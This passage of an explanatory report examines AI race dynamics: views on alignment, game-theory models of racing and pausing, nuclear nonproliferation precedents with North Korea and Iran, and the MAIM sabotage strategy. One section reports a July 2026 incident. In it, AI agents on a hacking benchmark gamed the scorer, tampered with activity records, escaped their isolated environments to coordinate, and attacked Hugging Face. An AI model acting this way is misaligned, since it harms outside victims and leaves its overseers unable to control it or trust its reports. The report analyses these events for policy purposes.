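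Others expect ordinary alignment methods to keep working. Developers show a model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its attempts, and train it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. These methods have made today's models much better at following instructions. On this view, developers can correct failures as they appear and use each generation of models to help check the next.

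These methods work regardless of the developer's intentions. North Korea could reward a model for loyalty to Kim Jong Un just as an American company rewards one for being polite. It could also start from an open model and remove its refusals, as Anthropic's researchers did with GLM-5.3. Improving these methods also makes a stolen model more useful to whoever stole it.

The two views therefore imply different dangers from the same government. Suppose North Korea stole a superintelligence from an American laboratory. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, Kim Jong Un's intentions would hardly matter, because the system would not serve him for long. The American company would have been in the same danger before the theft, so building the system first would not have protected anyone. If alignment is fairly easy, the danger is that the system would do exactly what Kim asked. Who had the most powerful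 AI would then matter a great deal, and the case for keeping a lead and guarding the weights would be much stronger.

People who fear a hostile state's superintelligence but not an American one usually assume that alignment will work. They may be right, but that assumption makes it harder to also argue that the hostile state would lose control. A middle position is that alignment takes skill and care, so the leading companies might manage it while a hurried or inexperienced government might not. No superintelligence exists, so nobody has tested any of this on one.

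### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest evidence on less powerful systems comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems. Some of the problems were so hard that their writers suspected they were impossible. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in separate, closed environments, but they turned a file-sharing system into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

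According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents developed a way to produce the answer to any problem without solving it properly. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their answers, and tampered with records of what they had done. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. One agent found login details and designed a malicious upload that made the company's server release unrelated files. Hundreds of other agents were using it within hours.

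OpenAI did not notice the attack at the time. It peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The evidence for this account comes from outside researchers as well as OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the week of 7 to 13 July, so it provides less evidence about how the behaviour developed in the months before.

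Both sides of the dispute over control can cite the incident. OpenAI wanted an honest measurement of its models' abilities, but the agents pursued a high score by cheating, hiding evidence and attacking another company. Training had produced a goal close to the intended one but different enough to cause a crime. However, the agents had more time and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of such cheating it has observed, though some still gets through. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that under current systems the laboratories can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments.

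At the least, the incident shows that a leading developer can fail to fully control how its AI agents pursue a goal it sets. A government might have the same problem, with less dramatic results. For example, if it rewarded AI agents for the number of spies they caught, they might report spies who don't exist.

### A secretive state with few specialists

North Korea or Iran would probably have less control over the same model than OpenAI did. They have fewer people who know how such systems fail, and they are unlikely to let outsiders investigate. METR thinks a full investigation into why agents misbehave could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

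Secrecy also keeps warnings from the people who need them. A 1983 test at a Soviet reactor showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase its power, but the operators at Chernobyl did not properly understand this danger when they pressed the shutdown button three years later. In a dictatorship, an engineer whose AI agents have gone wrong may also be afraid to report it.

A government that uses agents for hacking would also have more trouble noticing when its agents went wrong. OpenAI would have known from a foreign company's complaint that something was badly wrong, but North Korea's intelligence service might take the same complaint as a sign of success.

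Iran and North Korea do have some protection against losing control of their AI. Iran reportedly runs much of its military AI on closed networks, which would be harder for agents to escape, although agents used for hacking need internet access. Both countries also have few chips, and running 1,200 agents at once would take 384 H100s, on the earlier assumption that 16 can serve 50 agents. They also mostly use older models whose faults others have had time to discover. They are therefore probably worse at controlling any given model, but the models they have are probably less dangerous. Stealing a frontier model would remove much of this protection without making them any better at controlling it.

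### Whether fear restrains rulers

Yudkowsky and Soares expect rulers who understand the danger to hold back out of fear for their own lives. Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison, but the fear of nuclear war rests on clearer evidence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states know what nuclear war looks like, whereas the results of an AI race are far less certain. He was speaking about the fear of losing the race, but the results of losing control of AI are uncertain in the same way. The Hugging Face attack destroyed no cities, and an ambitious ruler could easily take it as proof that AI agents make good weapons.

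Autocrats have their own reasons to be careful with AI. Many stay in power by keeping any general or security chief from controlling too much force, and they might be just as suspicious of a machine or the engineers who run it. But AI could also make them feel safer. They could use it to watch officers who might plan a coup, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot at protesters.

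The Soviet Union faced a similar choice during the Cold War. Its leaders feared that an American attack would kill them before they could respond, so they built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the final step to launch it. Fear that a machine could start a war seems to have influenced the design, but it did not stop the project.

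Today's nuclear powers also promise to keep people in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means and have no way to hold each other to it.

Fear of losing control will probably affect some uses of AI much more than others. A ruler has good reason to keep an unreliable system away from his nuclear weapons and bodyguards, but much less reason to keep it away from his hackers, because when their AI agents go wrong, they mostly harm foreigners.

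## What models of races say about restraint by one party

The fourth premise of the objection is that restraint by the leading country makes it more likely that a hostile state will direct powerful AI. Researchers have tested this mainly with game theory, which works out what each side would do given what it wants and what it expects others to do. The results depend heavily on the payoffs a modeller assumes, so the models are better at showing which assumptions the premise depends on than whether it is true.

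### Two payoff tables

People who raise the objection usually treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a moderate chance of disaster makes the race a different game.

In the essay's model, two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. As an illustration, suppose both get 0 if neither builds. The first to build a system it can control gets 10, and the other loses 10. If the first system escapes control, both lose 90. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. With a 5 percent chance of losing control, country A's average payoffs are:

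| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −14 |
| A builds | 5 | −4.5 |

A does better by building in both columns. B's payoffs mirror A's, so both build and get −4.5, when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 percent chance of losing control, the payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −26 |
| A builds | −10 | −18 |

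Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and to build if B builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a race, and both sides prefer restraint.

The two games differ in whether a country prefers joint restraint to building alone. With these payoffs, it prefers joint restraint once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 percent. In general, the threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from disaster. The threshold is 1 percent if disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equal in size.

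The switching point does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because A doesn't lose in either of those outcomes. But the worse losing would be, the more A has to trust B. In the second table, A should hold back if it is at least 44 percent confident that B will. If losing were twice as bad, A would need to be at least 55 percent confident.

In both tables, A does worst when it holds back and B builds. The objection to a one-sided halt therefore still applies in the stag hunt, but the claim that any agreement would collapse does not.

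Some models still treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both sides cut safety work to the minimum. This result is almost inevitable because the formula has no term for a disaster. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a more distant one. Many governments may well see it that way.

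Players may not notice that they are in a dilemma, because unsafe development can pay more in every round while its risk adds up over the whole race. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both would therefore do better playing safe once the total risk of disaster passes about 13 percent.

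### How a close rival affects safety

In the payoff tables, a country can only build or hold back. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be by picking a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

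The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore does as badly from a rival's success as from a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability is greater by an amount Δ. The leader's best safety level follows in four steps:

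1. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − enmity).
4. The follower therefore stops competing when s × (1 − enmity) is at least s − Δ, which means when s is no more than Δ divided by enmity.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which matches the paper's formula. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, which leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 1 allows complete safety, because the follower could gain no more than that by dropping every precaution. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level that a small lead allows.

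The model does not convert leads into months, but if dropping all precautions saved a developer a year, China's lag of about seven months would give the United States a lead of 0.58 on the model's scale. At full enmity, the chance of disaster would be 42 percent. North Korea and Iran are much more than a year behind, so they would give the United States no reason to drop any precautions.

Adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. If capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2 and enmity is at its maximum, the modeled chance of disaster is 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five. A state that everyone knows to be far behind doesn't add to this danger, because it doesn't narrow the gap between the leader and the runner-up. But it could become a close rival by stealing the leader's weights, which is another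 reason to guard them.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be harmful. In the two-team example, both teams take full precautions if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. Teams that learn they are close have the most to gain from taking risks. However, when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own.

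### When pausing alone makes sense

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can race or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A pause is a delay for safety, so a country that pauses can still win, though its chances fall if the other races. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

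In a model of a race where the winner gets everything and the more capable side usually wins, a joint pause between equally capable countries is stable if losing control of AI is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For one country to pause while the other raced, losing control would have to be about nine times as bad as winning is good.

A moderate lead changes this a lot. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides race or both pause. The leader should pause, even if the follower races, when losing control is at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower should race against a paused leader unless that ratio is above 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

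This is the outcome that opponents of a pause fear. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 percent, but pausing is still its best choice, because the leader avoids the risk of causing a catastrophe itself. With a gap five times as large, a follower that raced against a paused leader would have about a 0.02 percent chance of winning. North Korea and Iran are probably closer to that case.

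*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the firm gets further ahead.

If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing without limit is not a stable outcome, but the firms can advance at the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, and the result of one firm's restraint depends on how the other responds.

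In one of their examples, a firm slightly ahead slows to the pace of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's expected payoff is 0.340, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.345 it would have expected had it raced from the start. The loss is this small partly because the example assumes a risk near the upper end of the middle range. Above that range, a leader that is level with safety research gains by keeping pace with it for a short while even if its rival never slows down, because there is no risk of disaster until the most capable system gets ahead of that research.

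Hidden progress makes cooperation harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that can conceal its work for long enough can build a large lead before its rival responds. More information therefore helps. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it usually increases the danger, because teams choose their precautions once and can't react to a breach. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a breach and react to it, which seems closer to reality for a slowdown lasting years. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, though governments care about more than profits.

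### How long a leader can stop

If the leader stopped, a follower could catch up in a time equal to the lead divided by the follower's speed. The lead is measured in years of progress at the leader's former speed, and the follower's speed as a fraction of that speed. A follower three years behind and moving half as fast would need 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 years. If the leader slowed down without stopping, the gap would close more slowly, at the difference between the two speeds.

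A follower that copies the leader's published or stolen models slows down when the leader does. Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from its own work and half from copying, and the copied half rises and falls in proportion to the leader's speed. The table compares this follower with one that works alone. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Leader's speed | Follower working alone catches up in | Follower that copies catches up in |
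|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 years | 12 years |
| A quarter of its former speed | 12 years | 48 years |
| Half its former speed | Never | Never, and the lead grows |

The column for the copying follower is somewhat optimistic, because existing models remain available after the leader stops. If the follower could keep learning from them at the old rate for two years, it would close one year of the gap. It would then need eight years to close the remaining two years of the gap on its own, so it would catch up after ten years.

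China is seven months behind. If the leader stopped, China would catch up in seven months at the leader's speed, or in 14 months at half that speed. We can't tell from China's present pace which speed it could sustain alone. While the gap stays at seven months, China is moving as fast as the leader, but some of that speed comes from copying and would disappear if the leader stopped.

North Korea and Iran depend almost completely on other countries' models. Copying could bring them level with the best model available to them, but they would have to train their own to pass it. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling three- to sixfold a year, a programme with about 2,900 H100 chips could match a possible frontier training run of late 2026 after 3.5 to 5.7 years. A pause could therefore last roughly that long before a small programme with enough chips might catch up, and limits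 on research would probably extend that time.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race also make it self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

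The first is war. If an American project would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to attack it before it succeeds. China might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no reason to race. It might also hold back if it could not see the project, though secrecy is unlikely at this scale, or if it expected to win the race itself, though a race that close would leave no time for safety. Espionage adds to the problem, because China can keep up if it can steal the work and has more reason to attack if it can't.

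A country that avoids war could still lose control of its AI system, and a system that can defeat the world's armies would then be as dangerous to its makers as to anyone else. The advantage would probably be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Finally, democracy could fail even if the system stayed under control. Whoever ran it, which might be one company or one part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country as over foreign armies.

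Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, though their printed payoff table fits this only if the column player's number is read first. With their payoffs, for a country to hold back, it would need to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival was doing so, so even weak verification would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, and add that deterrence could give cooperation time to work.

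*The Manhattan Trap* itself gives an example in which the United States would rationally build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers these two outcomes equally bad, building is the smaller risk. But an agreement might lower the chance that China builds, and if that chance fell below 10 percent, holding back would become the better choice.

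Another reply is that many people who want to race expect a large advantage but not a decisive one. They can favor competing without expecting China to risk war over it. Katzke and Futerman's argument is much weaker against them, though it works well against Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive advantage.

Both governments also have to see the danger. If A believes the risk of disaster is 20 percent and B believes it is 5 percent, A is in the second payoff table above and B is in the first. B will build no matter what A does, and A, knowing this, will build too. In a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion. In their model, countries have an incentive to accelerate until they create ways to coordinate, based on risks that each knows the other recognises. When the perceived harm exceeds the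 gain from being first, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

A rival also has to guess what the leader would do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a case in which the leader knows whether it would violate the rival's sovereignty but the rival does not. The leader can send a signal beforehand, which partly determines how much it would gain from later exploiting its advantage. A promise that the leader could break without penalty would do little to reassure Beijing, and after the war of 2026 it would probably do even less to reassure Tehran.

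Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman expected, because companies now use enormous data centres to serve ordinary customers. They thought a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. They acknowledge that a project would also be harder to detect if its training were spread over several sites or needed less compute.

### What the models leave out

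Most of these models have only two players, so North Korea and Iran do not appear in them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two equal racers but acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also take part. Smaller states matter more if a state can cause a disaster after losing the race than if the only question is who wins. Roussel and colleagues exclude that possibility by ending the race when one side succeeds. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate as AI spreads, including misuse and proliferation, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

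The models of states also treat each country as a single decision-maker with stable aims. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a visible lead now to a safer world later. The Chinese government could reasonably doubt that a new president would keep a predecessor's agreement. Chinese officials may also disagree with each other, though outsiders see less of that.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes war games in which races developed between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Races between companies were especially likely when governments let companies act freely and ignored the risks. If two American companies are racing mainly against each other, a treaty with China would not remove their reason to cut corners, but an American law might.

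Governments may also be wrong about who is ahead, because each side may have better models than it has released. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about the gap to make a joint pause easier to sustain, as the work of Armstrong and colleagues suggests. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest the opposite, because a government that cannot see its rival's progress cannot tell whether the rival is still holding back.

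Sudden breakthroughs would upset the pause calculation most, because it assumes steady progress. Suppose that one year into the pause, the follower that was three years behind found a new method worth two years of progress. It would catch up after two years instead of six. A leader that had kept its engineers and data centres ready could resume work before then, but only if it learned of the discovery in time.

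## Nuclear restraint, sabotage and deterrence as precedents

Models of AI races rely on assumptions about how governments respond to restraint. For North Korea and Iran there is also some historical evidence, because both signed agreements that limited their nuclear programmes. Iran's programme was later sabotaged and bombed, and some strategists expect states to use the same methods to hold back each other's AI.

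### North Korea's eight-year freeze

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material. In the early 1990s the agency found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. The country announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision a day before it would have taken effect.

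The United States considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1994 but negotiated the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea froze its working reactor, its plant for extracting plutonium and the construction of two larger reactors, and inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. In return, North Korea was to receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two new reactors less suited to producing material for bombs.

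The freeze lasted eight years. Oil often arrived late, and the new reactors fell years behind schedule. Meanwhile, North Korea secretly acquired technology for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the deal collapsed within months. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006 and had carried out six tests by the end of 2017.

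North Korea cheated on the Agreed Framework, mostly where inspectors were not looking, but the plutonium freeze had a lasting effect. North Korea never finished its two larger reactors, which by common estimates could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Outside estimates in 2025 put its arsenal at about 50 warheads. The agreement failed to prevent a North Korean bomb but probably kept the arsenal much smaller than it would have been.

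### Iran's deal and the American withdrawal

Under its 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suited to power reactors, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Iran also put about 13,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, into storage. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

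In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and restored sanctions. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that it did not cover missiles. The IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, and Iran kept to them for another year. It began to exceed them in mid-2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by April 2021. A bomb needs about 90 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, but most of the enrichment work is already done at 60 percent.

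By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

Iran accepted strict nuclear limits and broke them only after the United States had left the deal, which is evidence against the claim that a hostile state will carry on whatever others do. But Iran might not have kept to the limits for the full 15 years, and it had hidden enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow until others exposed them in 2002 and 2009. The episode also suggests that the leading country could be the one to abandon an AI agreement.

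### Stuxnet and the air strikes

Sabotage began before the deal. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the equipment that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz. It changed their speed until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged responsibility.

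The Stuxnet worm forced Iran to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Obama administration officials told The New York Times that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts doubted this because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising during 2010, though nobody knows how much faster it would have risen without Stuxnet. The effect was temporary, and the 2015 nuclear deal took about 13 times as many centrifuges out of use as the worm did.

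Bombing did far more damage. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began its attack the next day, and the United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June, according to an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant known to be operating, and more strikes on nuclear sites followed in the 2026 war.

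It also ended most inspections. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA that July. In September the two agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November.

### The two programmes in late 2026

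The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the most highly enriched material was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That impression is a guess, because nobody outside Iran has measured the material for more than a year.

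The IAEA is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that inspectors don't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The IAEA has not accused Iran of diverting uranium to a weapon, but says it cannot rule this out. Iran has long denied wanting a weapon.

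Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack. But it also said it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. Talks on limiting the programme have not started.

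Iran remains in the NPT for now. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, called for a discussion about leaving, and members of parliament debated the subject the next day (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that the chairman of parliament's national security committee has said parliament could pass a withdrawal law very quickly if the leadership decided on one. A foreign ministry spokesman said no decision to withdraw had reached the ministry, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

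North Korea is still expanding its uranium enrichment. It has admitted no inspectors since 2009, and its talks with Trump collapsed in 2019. In 2026 it added a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon and probably began operating an annex at Kangson. It then extended the original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Kim Jong Un has said he might return to talks if Washington drops its "hostile policy" and accepts North Korea as a nuclear state.

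### Whether the treaty failed

North Korea is the best evidence that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed. It joined, cheated, left after giving notice, and now has an arsenal that no government seriously expects it to surrender. Sanctions made the programme more expensive but did not stop it. Iran stayed in the treaty and still enriched uranium to just short of bomb grade, since the treaty sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes.

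The four countries that acquired the bomb outside the group of recognised nuclear powers are weaker evidence against the Non-Proliferation Treaty than they first appear, because three of them, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined it. Israel had probably built its first weapons before the treaty took effect in 1970. North Korea is the only country that has joined the treaty, left it and built a bomb.

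One reason to think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked is that few countries have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and about 190 countries belong to the treaty. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. South Korea and Japan both have the industry to build a bomb, but neither has done so, even though North Korea breached the treaty and has had nuclear weapons for 20 years.

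The treaty only partly explains this. Countries that did not want the bomb had little reason to refuse to sign. South Korea and Japan also rely on American promises to defend them, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret programmes. The treaty probably helped by giving governments a reason to expect restraint from their neighbours and by making it easier to see who was breaking the rules, but it worked alongside alliances, pressure and controls on technology.

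The nuclear record supports the idea that an agreement can keep the number of dangerous programmes small, but gives much less reason to think one can stop every determined state. Whether an AI agreement would have to stop every such state depends on how much harm one holdout could do. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal, one successful cheat would make a treaty a failure. But a holdout would also have to be able to build a superintelligence, and North Korea is much further from that than it was from a plutonium bomb in 1994, when it already had a reactor.

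Tehran may draw a third conclusion. *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, presents the attacks as proof that international safeguards failed. Iran admitted inspectors and the United States bombed it, while North Korea expelled them and built weapons, and the American president is now eager to meet its leader. The comparison leaves out Iran's breaches and the fact that North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery long before it had a bomb. It is still persuasive to a government under threat, and could make such a government reluctant to open its data centres to inspectors.

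### Watching uranium and watching AI

An AI agreement would need its own inspectors, and some of their work would be easier than the IAEA's. A large training run uses a great deal of electricity, while an enrichment plant can use remarkably little. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours for each unit, which gives:

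5,000 × 50 = 250,000 kilowatt-hours

That averages about 29 kilowatts over a year. The cluster needed to train a model like Grok 4 would draw about 190 megawatts, more than 6,000 times as much. Even if North Korea's centrifuges were ten times less efficient, a plant making one bomb a year would be far easier to hide than the cluster.

However, finding a building does not establish what it is for. Satellite images showed the IAEA that a second plant was being built at Yongbyon, but the agency identified it by comparing those images with photographs that state media published after Kim Jong Un visited in June, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The photographs showed centrifuges on two floors, with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. A photograph of server racks, by contrast, would not show whether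 they were training a model or running one.

| What inspectors would watch | How easily it spreads | What they could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Slowly, since every kilogram has to be made | Weights and seals, but a few hundred kilograms are easy to move |
| Centrifuges | Slowly, in specialised workshops | Purchases of unusual parts |
| AI chips | Slowly, from a handful of factories | Sales records and shipments |
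| Data centres | Slowly, over months or years | Power lines, cooling and heat |
| Model weights | In hours, by copying | Very little outside the developer's own systems |
| Algorithms | In a conversation or a paper | Almost nothing |

Chips are therefore the closest equivalent to uranium. They are hard to make, and an agreement could track them from the factory onwards. The comparison weakens over time because the compute needed for a given level of AI has been falling several-fold a year, while the amount of uranium in a bomb stays roughly the same. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and they could not stop a model from spreading once its weights were public.

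Inspection can also put the inspected country at risk. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and The Business Times notes that attacks have twice followed IAEA findings. This does not show that the findings caused the attacks, since the United States and Israel have their own intelligence. But a register of data centres would give attackers a list of targets, and a weak state might agree to one only if it came with some protection against attack.

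### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states will restrain each other even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a country has a strong reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, whether or not the rival could control the result.

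A government that understands this should expect sabotage if it openly tries to gain a monopoly, and so should not try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe it already describes relations between the AI powers, and they give an example of how the attacks might escalate:

1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
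2. secret sabotage, such as stealing weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

They expect physical attacks to be unnecessary in most cases. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck, as the operators at Natanz did at first. They think burying a data centre would offer little protection. It could take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get at it.

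Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable. They compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war unharmed. They also want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, place data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. AI systems might carry out some inspections and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets.

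*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. Yet the paper's own plan also relies on inspections and might delay superintelligence. It differs from an enforced treaty mainly in that states threaten sabotage first and may negotiate an agreement later.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose denial instead of deterrence for terrorists and what they call rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, stop smuggling and require chips to report their location. Developers would guard their weights and screen users, as companies that make DNA to order can check requests for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues say deterrence would be of little use if "rogue regimes" obtained large numbers of chips, so the two plans depend on each other.

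### Detection, thresholds and escalation

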